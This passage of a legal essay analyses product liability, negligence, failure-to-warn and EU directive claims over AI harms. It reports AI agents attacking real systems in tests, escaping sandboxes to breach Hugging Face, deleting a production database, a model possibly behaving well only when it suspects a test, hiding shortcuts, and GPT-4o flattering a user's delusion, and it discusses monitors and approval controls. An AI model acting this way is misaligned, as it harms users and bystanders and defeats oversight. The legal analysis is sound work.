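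The experiments also show how hard it can be to find a safer model for comparison. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A claimant might offer the exception, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, as the alternative design, but the researchers think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. If it is careful only when it suspects a test, it would not have prevented the claimant's injury.

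Product liability would have been a poor fit even if the attack had succeeded. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), which established strict product liability in California, the court described a manufacturer who puts an article on the market "knowing that it is to be used without inspection for defects". AISI, unlike an ordinary customer, was running the model to inspect it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that fit the label of goal misgeneralization less well. In tests built by an outside partner, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. An agent that attacks a target its testers have described as imaginary may be pursuing exactly the goal they gave it. A claimant would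 have a more direct complaint against whoever made the configuration mistake.

### PocketOS and agents on the market

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. Product liability law fits this incident much better because the agent was a commercial product that a customer was using, and the deletion was plainly an act rather than an opinion.

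It is less clear that goal misgeneralization was to blame. If the agent mistook the live data for a test copy, the problem was a lack of skill, not a wrong goal. If it recognised the data and deleted it anyway to get past an obstacle, it was competently pursuing the wrong goal, but the cause could have been a badly designed reward rather than goal misgeneralization. The developer can also argue that the customer's set-up contributed to the loss, since the agent needed access to the database to delete it. PocketOS's simplest argument would be that a coding agent should not be able to destroy live data without a person's approval. It would still face the limits on compensation for purely financial loss.

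Bystanders may also have stronger cases in the future, because developers are releasing models that behave like the ones in these tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI ran these simulations before OpenAI released Astra, with the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, turned off. If a customer's copy of Astra attacked a stranger's system today, OpenAI could not argue that it had never distributed the model, but it could argue that customers get the model with the classifiers on. A jury would have to judge the product as sold, so the evidence would have to show how often attacks get past the classifiers.

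### Negligence

A bystander who has no product claim can still sue for negligence. Mukherjee and Chang note that the Restatement's product rules cover commercial sellers, but its duty of reasonable care covers anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. A company can therefore be negligent in testing a prototype it never meant to sell.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident contains plenty of facts that could support a design-defect claim. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it should not have had. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the May discovery was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI now says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Before the incident, it already had monitors reading models' reasoning for signs of misconduct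 during many of its training runs, but not during these tests. It believes that the monitors it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI didn't need hindsight to run the monitors it already had on a test of hacking ability. It can fairly argue that its current monitors benefit from hindsight and that the agents exploited flaws nobody had known about, but those points concern what it could have prevented in July. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI involved different failures but the same lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. On his view, a court could find a company careless without knowing why its agents misbehaved.

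Bryan Choi, a law professor and one of the leading advocates of the negligence approach, argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that negligence directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems, while strict liability and product liability direct it to the technology. Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, thinks negligence is too narrow. Courts usually consider whether a company failed to take a particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have trained or run the system at all. A developer that took every known precaution would not be negligent, even if those precautions together were inadequate.

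### Abnormally dangerous activities

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which is an old category of strict liability. In the standard example, a company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for the damage even if it was careful. The rule applies to activities rather than products, so it would not matter that OpenAI never sold its prototype.

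Under the third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. California courts have traditionally weighed six similar factors from the second Restatement, including the activity's value to the community.

Judges have kept the category small. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), for example, a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that had shipped it. He reasoned that careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough.

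OpenAI could make the same argument. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of task. It found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. If ordinary safeguards are that effective, the problem was their absence, which a claimant can call negligence.

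A hundredfold reduction may still leave a large risk, however. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 tests and, without the safeguards, 2% of them lead to an attempted break-in. The safeguards would reduce the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10. Even 10 attempts to break into other people's systems might be a serious risk, especially if the agents become more capable each year.

Claimants would also have to define the activity carefully. Using AI is now so common that a judge would probably reject the label for AI development in general. Running hacking agents with reduced safeguards is much less common, so a claim about that has a better chance. The physical harm requirement is harder to avoid. Stolen code and exposed passwords don't obviously meet it, so the Hugging Face incident might not be covered. The rule could apply to an agent that damaged a hospital's equipment.

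Weil would also allow punitive damages in cases over smaller accidents, so that a developer pays in advance for some of the risk of disasters too large to insure. Irreplaceable Education Fund, one of four advocacy groups that sued the leading AI companies in November 2026, cites a recent securities filing in which Anthropic reportedly warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning supports Weil's premise that ordinary compensation cannot deter the worst outcomes. Critics can answer that damages are meant to respond to what happened to the claimant, and that legislatures are better placed than juries to put a price on disasters that have not occurred.

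### Iowa's claim and the Public Citizen suit

State officials and advocacy groups have begun to challenge agent testing through other kinds of law. Iowa is one of eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and they cite its admissions about the Hugging Face incident in their allegations about rogue agents. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa also brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count concerns what the company did before any release, where product liability is weakest. If it succeeds, other states could copy it, but a judgment for Iowa would not by itself compensate a company whose systems the agents entered.

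The November suit by the four advocacy groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, relies on California's Unfair Competition Law rather than product liability. The law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under it, a court can order a company to stop such a practice or return money, but cannot award damages.

Their complaint alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also alleges that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions" and have no reliable way to control them. The groups can make that accusation without determining which failures were reward hacking and which were goal misgeneralization.

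The groups must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an advocacy group can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter an unfair practice, so the groups have a plausible argument. They would then need to persuade a judge to write an order that a company could follow. An order to monitor all tests of hacking agents would be reasonably clear, but no developer yet knows how to guarantee compliance with an order to make models act as intended.

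### Training as an alternative design

A claimant who does have a product claim must point to a safer design. For goal misgeneralization, the obvious one is more varied training. The CoinRun researchers moved the coin in a few training levels, and the developer of the server agent could similarly add exercises in which the largest files are valuable.

Developers of an agent that works on real computers have a much harder time knowing what to vary in training. After an accident, a claimant can always identify the missing training exercise, just as anyone can see that the coin should have moved. This argument is easier to make in California, which accepts hindsight, than under the Restatement, which requires the claimant to prove that the exercise was a reasonable addition at the time of release and would have worked.

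Since the incident, OpenAI has planned several kinds of training that claimants could cite. It is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions even after finding exposed passwords. These plans describe feasible projects but are not yet evidence of how well the resulting models will behave.

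There is some evidence that broader training can work. Kutasov and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in one test built on fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

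A claimant could use these results to argue that a developer should teach a model reasons as well as examples. The usual way to prove that a fix works is for an expert to retrain a model on scenarios like the accident and show that it now behaves well in them. But the developer can cite Kutasov and colleagues to argue that this is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team warned more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Mythos 5 described the harm correctly and then attacked, which is at least consistent with this. Near-zero misbehaviour on one test therefore shouldn't persuade a jury that the same training would have prevented an accident during a long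 task. Lindsey's remark only partly helps developers, however, because a company that knows its training may not carry over has more reason to limit what its agents can do.

### Permissions and human approval

Limits on access are easier to prove because they don't depend on what the model has learned. The developer of the server agent could let it move files to a holding folder but not delete them, and an engineer could demonstrate in an afternoon that this saves the invoices. The drawbacks are also easy to state: the folder takes up space, and someone has to empty it.

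Human approval takes more time. Suppose a job has 200 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing every step would take 100 minutes, which could defeat the purpose of having an agent. If only 10 of the steps are hard to reverse, reviewing those would take 5 minutes. A jury could reasonably think that protecting a company's records justifies 5 minutes of review but not 100.

The developer can object that people who see many approval requests start granting them without reading. That is a good reason to ask rarely and to make clear what will happen if the user agrees. Automatic review can also do some of the checking. OpenAI ran its existing review system on a set of the agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

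Developers will also say that customers choose how much freedom to give an agent, and that many want one that works overnight without asking for approval. That argument is strongest where the customer knowingly turned off a safeguard. It is weaker if the safeguard was off by default, because the developer chose that default. It also has less force against an injured bystander's claim, because the bystander had no part in the choice.

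Permissions only help if the agent cannot get around them. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems had no permission to use the internet but got onto it anyway. For an agent that capable, a claimant would have to propose stronger isolation and a monitor able to stop the run, and show that these measures would have worked.

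## Failure to warn

A warning protects only people who notice it and act on it, while limits on an agent's access protect even customers who know nothing about the risks. But a warning costs far less than retraining a model, and a claimant who alleges a failure to warn doesn't have to propose a safer model.

Under section 2(c) of the third Restatement, a product is defective if "reasonable instructions or warnings" could have reduced its foreseeable risks and their absence made it not reasonably safe. In California, a maker must warn of substantial dangers that ordinary consumers would not have recognised and that were known or knowable from the science available when it distributed the product. The state's supreme court explained this rule in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case. A company that reasonably decides a known risk is too small to mention is not negligent,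 but it could still be strictly liable for failing to warn of it.

Developers knew about sycophancy before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but it is less clear when they knew, or could have known, that sycophancy might worsen a psychiatric illness.

### Content, placement, timing and audience

In a short notice below ChatGPT's message box, OpenAI tells users that the chatbot can make mistakes and that they should check important information. That is a sensible warning for errors such as a wrong train time, but it doesn't tell users that a sycophantic model's mistakes tend to favour what they already believe. A more specific warning might state the danger, who is most at risk and what they can do about it: "This chatbot tends to agree with you. It can make a false belief or a dangerous plan sound right. If you have ever had mania or psychosis, ask someone you trust to watch how you use it."

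A developer can object that it would need dozens of such warnings, on everything from tax to medicines. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a worker burned by propane wanted a more detailed label on the cylinders. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said that each extra item on a label "dilutes the punch of every other item". This is a good reason to avoid a long list, but it does little to justify leaving out one sentence about a tendency that affects advice on almost every subject.

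A warning in the terms of service will reach few people. Developers can put warnings in the model's replies instead, and they used to do so more often. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022, but in 0.97% in 2025. A claimant can cite the earlier figure to show that such warnings are feasible. Developers may respond that users had learned to skip them.

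Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI over its GPT-4o model. His complaint, which Tech Justice Law and another legal group filed, says that GPT-4o reinforced his belief that he was Jesus Christ before he attempted suicide in spring 2025. It accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users about psychological dependency, harmful content, the limits of its safety features and the special dangers to vulnerable people.

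When Lines started using ChatGPT in August 2023, he asked for a poem about a pizzeria. A warning about delusions would have meant little to him then, and he might have forgotten it by the time he became ill. But the complaint says that by autumn 2024 he had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication. It also says he had read clinical literature about his disorder and kept up regular treatment. He might well have heeded a specific warning at that point, several months before the manic episode in February 2025.

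A warning may need to reach someone other than the user. In *Garcia*, as Rinkerman (2026) describes in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, Judge Conway ruled that Megan Garcia had stated a failure-to-warn claim by alleging that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known of its dangers. Lines similarly says that a warning would have led his family and friends to monitor his use. His argument is harder to make, because a company can't normally write to an adult customer's relatives. It would have to warn the public and hope the relatives noticed.

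A warning may be useless to a bystander. The estate of Tiru Chabba, who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and that OpenAI failed to warn the public. Law360 reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the shooting suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. Even if that argument fails, it is hard to see what Chabba could have done with a warning about ChatGPT. His estate's design claim, that the system should have passed the conversations to a human reviewer, makes more sense.

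### Warning someone the product is persuading

A sycophantic chatbot may weaken the judgment that a user needs to apply a warning. A label on a drain cleaner works because the product doesn't affect the buyer's ability to read it. Participants in the *Science* experiments didn't seem to recognise flattery as such, and it affected them whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

According to the complaint, Lines told GPT-4o that he was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". It replied that doubt was "part of the journey" and compared him with Moses and John the Baptist. He had already thought of the right warning, and the chatbot talked him out of it, so a line of small print below that reply would probably have had little effect.

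Research on labels and disclaimers gives some support to this pessimism. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed AI-written arguments about public policy to 1,601 Americans. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. About 95% of the people who saw an authorship label believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how much their opinions changed.

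*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested warnings more directly. It gave 400 people a language model's advice on hard logic and estimation problems, along with one of three interventions, including a written disclaimer. The interventions reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but generally didn't make them better at relying on the model only when it was right. The participants were solving puzzles, not experiencing mania, so the study can't show what a specific warning would do for someone like Lines. But it suggests that a general notice makes people more cautious without showing them where caution is needed.

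Developers could show a stronger warning only to users who seem unwell. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then for every million users it would flag 630 correctly and about 9,990 wrongly. Only about 6% of the people who saw the warning would need it. If the warning is a short message, the other 94% lose a few seconds, which a jury might consider a minor burden. Wrong flags would be much more serious if the system ended the conversation or contacted a relative.

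A warning may also fail to protect the developer. Under the Restatement's commentary, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should do so rather than leave a significant risk and warn about it. The Texas Supreme Court applied that principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic ignored a prominent label and put a 16-inch tyre on a slightly larger wheel, and the tyre exploded. The company still lost, because a safer tyre was feasible. By the same reasoning, a developer that could have trained a less sycophantic model can't rely on having warned users about the sycophancy.

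### System cards as warnings and as evidence

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, limits and risks. Some companies also publish longer risk reports. Researchers and journalists read these documents closely, but most people who use a chatbot to discuss a divorce will never see them. A court is therefore unlikely to accept a system card as an adequate warning to consumers. It might accept one as an adequate warning to a business that builds its own product on the model, since the business's engineers can fairly be expected to look up the known risks.

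System cards are much more useful to claimants as evidence of what the developer knew. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that some users in early testing wrote to the model in ways that suggested a bond, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said emotional reliance needed further study. Adam Raine died eight months later, so the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have known about emotional reliance by then.

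Florida uses an older document in the same way. The complaint that the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) filed in June cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". But that sentence describes what could happen after "unsafe inputs", such as a request for criminal advice. Florida's warning claim concerns suggestions that ChatGPT makes without being asked, so the report proves that OpenAI knew about a related danger but doesn't prove that it knew about the one alleged.

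If courts treat every disclosed risk as an admission, developers have a reason to disclose less. California's rule reduces that incentive, because a developer must also warn of knowable risks. A developer that published nothing could still be liable for failing to warn of a risk described in the scientific literature.

### Warning users after release

A maker's duty to warn can continue after the sale. Under section 10 of the third Restatement, a seller must warn later if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify people who probably don't know about the risk, it can reach them effectively, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. California courts have also allowed negligence claims against makers who learned of a danger after the sale and did too little about it.

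A stepladder company may not know who bought its ladders, but the operator of a hosted chatbot usually has an account for each regular user and can show them a warning the next time they log in. The parties are likely to dispute only how serious the risk is.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what this duty could require. Withdrawing the flattering version prevented further flattery, but it didn't undo advice people had already received. Someone who had stopped taking a medicine because the chatbot praised the decision would still have been in danger after the old version returned. A message inside ChatGPT advising people to reconsider any major decision they had discussed over those few days would have cost very little.

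Claimants can also argue that the developer of a hosted chatbot supplies it again each time someone uses it. On that view, OpenAI supplied GPT-4o to Lines every time he opened the app, so the relevant date for what was known or knowable would be February or March 2025 rather than May 2024. The developer may answer that the product was complete when it released the weights. That answer is more convincing for a design claim than for a warning claim, because adding a warning doesn't require new weights.

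Developers who publish a model's weights are less able to warn users. People can download the files and run them on their own computers without an account, so the developer can do little more than post a notice and hope they read it.

### What to tell the owner of an agent

A warning about goal misgeneralization is harder to write, because the developer knows that agents sometimes pursue unintended goals but not which goal a particular agent will pursue. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes a server's largest files, nobody could have warned about large files before the first accident. A warning that "this agent may pursue goals you did not intend" would be true but wouldn't help the customer decide anything.

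Drug makers face a similar problem with rare reactions. They can't predict which patient will react badly, but they can describe the signs and tell patients when to stop taking the drug. The developer of an agent can likewise describe the damage, the circumstances that make it more likely, and the precautions. For example, the developer could write, "This agent may delete files permanently, even if you tell it not to. The risk is higher in long tasks and tasks with no solution. Keep a backup that the agent can't reach."

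The words "even if you tell it not to" would be particularly valuable, because most customers probably assume that an agent will obey a clear prohibition. But Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after researchers had added one. Customers need to know when a developer has seen such a result. Google's disclosure that a training error taught a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them is also relevant to anyone who checks an agent's work by reading the agent's own account of it.

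Warnings are more likely to help with agents than with sycophantic chatbots, because the person who reads the warning is usually a manager or engineer whose judgment the product hasn't affected and who can quickly change the agent's permissions. But the law also protects expert customers less. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a maker need not warn trained users about a danger they already know or should know. A developer would argue that software engineers already know they need backups, but it could not use that defense for a danger that only its own tests had revealed.

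After the first accident, the developer knows of a specific failure as well as the general type. If a customer reports that the agent deleted the customer's largest files, the duty to warn after sale applies, and a short message to every other customer could prevent the same accident from happening again.

### The state suits

Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, brought ten counts, including one of strict liability for failure to warn. It alleges that OpenAI never warned that ChatGPT might make unprompted suggestions about self-harm or violence, or that it could cause cognitive decline or behavioural addiction in teenagers. Florida must prove both that these risks exist and that OpenAI didn't warn of them, and cognitive decline will probably be the hardest to establish.

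Other counts are based on what OpenAI did say. The complaint quotes the company's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It also describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, and posts that promote it for managing healthcare. Florida alleges that none of them disclosed that ChatGPT can be wrong.

Misleading claims and missing warnings are different wrongs, though one advertisement can be evidence of both. A company that never mentions safety makes no false promise about it but may still have failed to warn. Even with a full printed warning, a company may mislead people if it tells parents in its advertising that the product is safe. Florida's consumer law covers any statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, so the state also lists the missing warnings under its consumer-law claim.

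The consumer law has a practical advantage for the state because it covers services as well as goods. Florida's complaint says in one paragraph that chatbots "provide an online service" and in another that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI can exploit that inconsistency against the strict liability counts, but not against the deception counts. The free-speech defence is also weaker against the deception counts, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, whereas an injured person suing for failure to warn has to show that a warning would have prevented the injury.

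*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. The motion also targets the chatbot's use of first-person language and the way it prolongs conversations, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Unlike an order about advertising, an order about how ChatGPT speaks would require a design change.

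Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as unfounded safety claims, particularly those OpenAI made to parents. The states say the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ contributed to a false appearance of safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the suits also accuse the company of failing to disclose known risks and seek penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT.

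*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI defends its safety claims by pointing to its safeguards for teenagers, its reminders to take breaks and its work with outside experts. The company also says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could still include a small number of very heavy users, who are the people a warning about dependency would be for. OpenAI could argue more persuasively that "safety is core to our mission" states an aim and makes no factual promise, although "safe by default" is closer to one.

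Texas sued later in October, also over claims that ChatGPT is safe, and California followed in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A coalition of 42 states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June. The subpoena specifically covers sycophancy, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026), so it may produce documents that show what the company knew and when.

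Evidence of reassuring advertising could also help injured users. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), a drug company had warned doctors that an antibiotic could cause a fatal blood disorder, but its sales staff promoted the drug heavily. California's supreme court held that a jury could find that the promotion cancelled out the warning. A user who saw the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes could similarly argue that an advertisement inviting people to trust ChatGPT with their health cancelled out that notice.

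## Defectiveness under the revised EU directive

A European court would consider the notice, the advertisement and the model's design together, because the Directive has one test for every kind of defect. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The claimant doesn't have to classify the defect as one of manufacture, design or warnings, or propose a safer design. This avoids several difficulties that AI causes in American law, such as deciding whether a model's "intended design" is its weights, its training plan or its behavioural specification. An agent that deletes the wrong files can be defective whether reward hacking or goal misgeneralization caused the error.

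The word "entitled" makes the test different from California's consumer expectations test. Under the recitals, a court decides objectively how much safety the general public is entitled to expect, regardless of what a particular person expected. People who have learned to expect flattery from chatbots may therefore still be entitled to something safer. The objective test can also hurt a claimant who believed that a chatbot is never wrong, because the public is not entitled to expect that. The Directive has no formula for weighing a design's risks against its benefits, so much will depend on the judge.

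### Advice as information

A sycophancy claim could fail before a court considers defectiveness, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. Gerhard Wagner (2026), a prominent German scholar of liability law, thinks this exclusion covers what chatbots tell people. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an opinion for the German parliament's legal committee, he imagines the Court of Justice's horseradish case with a chatbot in place of the newspaper. He concludes that product liability would not cover the chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice, even if the reader fell ill. He approves of that result because he thinks a test of defectiveness is a poor way to balance freedom of information against the rights of the people the information concerns.

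That reason is strongest when a chatbot says something false about a third person, and weaker when it encourages a user's own delusion, because then nobody's reputation or privacy is at stake. Wagner also accepts that the Court relied heavily on the distinction between products and services, and that the Directive has weakened this distinction by covering some digital services. His example is a single piece of bad advice, so the objection is weaker against a claimant who pleads a general tendency to flatter, and it doesn't help the developer of an agent that deletes files.

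### The listed circumstances

Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances and lists nine. The first is the product's presentation and characteristics, including its labelling, design and instructions. A developer that promotes a chatbot for managing healthcare, or an agent for working overnight without supervision, raises the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. A published behavioural specification probably counts as presentation too. OpenAI, for example, has stated that its assistant should not flatter users. An American court may dismiss that statement as a mere aim, but a European court can consider it without deciding whether it describes a design. The European court may still give the statement little weight, since few members of the public have read it.

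Warnings lower expectations of safety only up to a point. According to the directive's recitals, they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Warnings that chatbots make mistakes or that files may be lost would not excuse a chatbot that flatters users to a dangerous degree or an agent that regularly deletes files against instructions.

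Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The recitals mention machine operators who lose concentration and the behaviour of children. The first example fits an AI agent's owner who has approved 40 requests in a row and stopped reading them. The second fits a teenager who confides in a chatbot, regardless of its terms of use.

Another factor is the specific needs of the group the product is intended for. A company that sells a companion app to lonely people has to consider how lonely people react to constant agreement. Against the developer of a general chatbot, a claimant who was in a manic episode can rely on foreseeable use instead. The developer can say it didn't intend the product for people in that state, but with hundreds of millions of users, it can easily foresee that some will be ill. For agents, the intended users' needs may favour the developer.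 Engineers know how to restrict permissions, so a tool made for them may need fewer built-in limits than one made for families.

The foreseeable effect of other products matters most for agents, since goal misgeneralization appears in situations that training didn't cover. A household agent might use a photo archive, a bank's website and another company's agent in one afternoon. If its developer sold it to work with other software, the developer can expect those encounters, though it might not foresee a particular effect. This factor can also apply to a sycophantic chatbot that reads data from a health tracker and interprets the numbers to suit the user.

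Courts also consider recalls and other safety measures, whether an authority or the maker takes them. If the Directive had applied in April 2025, a court could have considered OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update. Under the recitals, such a step does not by itself create a presumption of defectiveness. Under Article 7, the release of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective. GPT-5's lower rate of sycophancy could support a case against GPT-4o, but the claimant would also need other evidence.

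When a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court must also take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. Most chatbots and agents don't have that purpose, but a monitor sold to stop dangerous agents does. Such a monitor might fail through goal misgeneralization. If every dangerous command in its training contained the word "delete", it might learn to look for that word and miss a command that overwrites the same files. It might also fail through sycophancy, by accepting whatever excuse the agent gives.

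The recitals also let a court find a product defective without examining it, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. All users of a model version share the same weights, so one successful claim could make later claims much easier. But the recital introduces this rule for products subject to particularly high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, and a court might not put a chatbot in that group.

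### Fixed weights and unexpected behaviour

Article 7 also covers the effect of a product's ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. The reason given in recital 32 is that people may legitimately expect software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a maker who gives a product the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour does harm. This sounds like a description of goal misgeneralization, but whether it applies is debatable. A commercial model's weights usually stay fixed until the next update, so a model that pursues the wrong goal in a new situation may not have "developed" that behaviour.

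On a narrow reading, the recital covers only behaviour that a product learns after release, which would exclude the CoinRun agent's. The agent had learned to run to the right before anyone moved the coin, and the new levels only exposed the habit. The recital's wording supports this reading, because its conclusion begins with "Consequently" and follows a sentence about products that learn after release. Other recitals deal with the "continuous learning of an AI system" and with defects that arise after release through machine learning. The explanatory memorandum to the German government's 2026 bill to implement the Directive, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, likewise refers to harm from AI systems that can continue learning.

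On a broad reading, a product develops unexpected behaviour whenever that behaviour first appears in use, even if the model hasn't changed. A developer that trains a model has chosen a method whose results it can't fully predict. People expect a model's algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour just as much when the model is frozen as when it is still learning. It would also be strange to treat the maker of a product that became dangerous more strictly than the maker of one that was dangerous from the start.

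The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it doesn't help developers much. Article 7's list is not exhaustive, so a frozen model can still be defective under the general test. A developer that argues the dangerous tendency did not develop after release also admits that it was already there, and so cannot use the defence that the defect arose later.

The broad reading goes too far if it makes developers liable for every harmful surprise. Claimants would then hardly need to discuss what safety people are entitled to expect, but a recital can only guide the interpretation of an article, not replace it, and Article 7 treats learning as only one circumstance to consider. The word "remain" also suggests that the recital is meant to stop makers from escaping liability they would otherwise have, rather than to create a new kind.

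Some products can change without any change to their weights. A chatbot with memory may become more agreeable as it collects a user's opinions. An agent may keep notes on earlier tasks or gain access to a new tool. Both seem to fit the phrase "learn or acquire new features". Memory is probably the best way to use this factor in a sycophancy case, since developers have known about flattery for years and can hardly call it unexpected.

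### Updates and control after release

A court would normally judge a kettle by the safety people could expect when its maker sold it. If a maker keeps control of a product after releasing it, Article 7 refers instead to the moment when that control ends. A maker keeps control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company, so a developer that hosts a chatbot keeps control while the service runs. If a model is released in January 2027 and injures someone in January 2029, the court would presumably ask what safety people could expect in 2029. This could be much better for claimants than the third Restatement, which requires them to show that a safer design was feasible at the time of release.

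The Directive lists the date among the circumstances to consider when judging whether a product was defective, while the German government's bill makes it the basis for that judgment.

A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release, but not if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to maintain safety. A developer whose update makes a sound model sycophantic therefore cannot use this defence.

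A missing update is harder to assess. Suppose a developer learns in March that its chatbot encourages delusions and has a fix ready in April, but doesn't release it until June. Article 11 seems to cover this delay, but the matching recital is mostly about security vulnerabilities and adds that the Directive does not require makers to provide updates. Someone harmed in May could argue more simply that the chatbot was already defective at release, so the defence was never available.

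Developers who publish a model's weights can't install a safer version on someone else's computer. Under the directive's recitals, a maker should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

### Developer, fine-tuner and deployer

One company may train a general AI model, another may fine-tune it (train it further on examples for a particular purpose), and a third, the deployer, may offer it to the public in an app. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable, and the Directive defines "manufacturer" to include a company that puts its own name on a product someone else made. A deployer that sells the app under its own brand therefore can't avoid liability by saying that it only rented the model.

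The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. This applies when the manufacturer of the finished product built the component in or agreed to its use. If the user adds a component without that agreement, the user may have a claim only against the component's maker.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor can also become liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. These rules matter for AI because many leading developers are American or Chinese.

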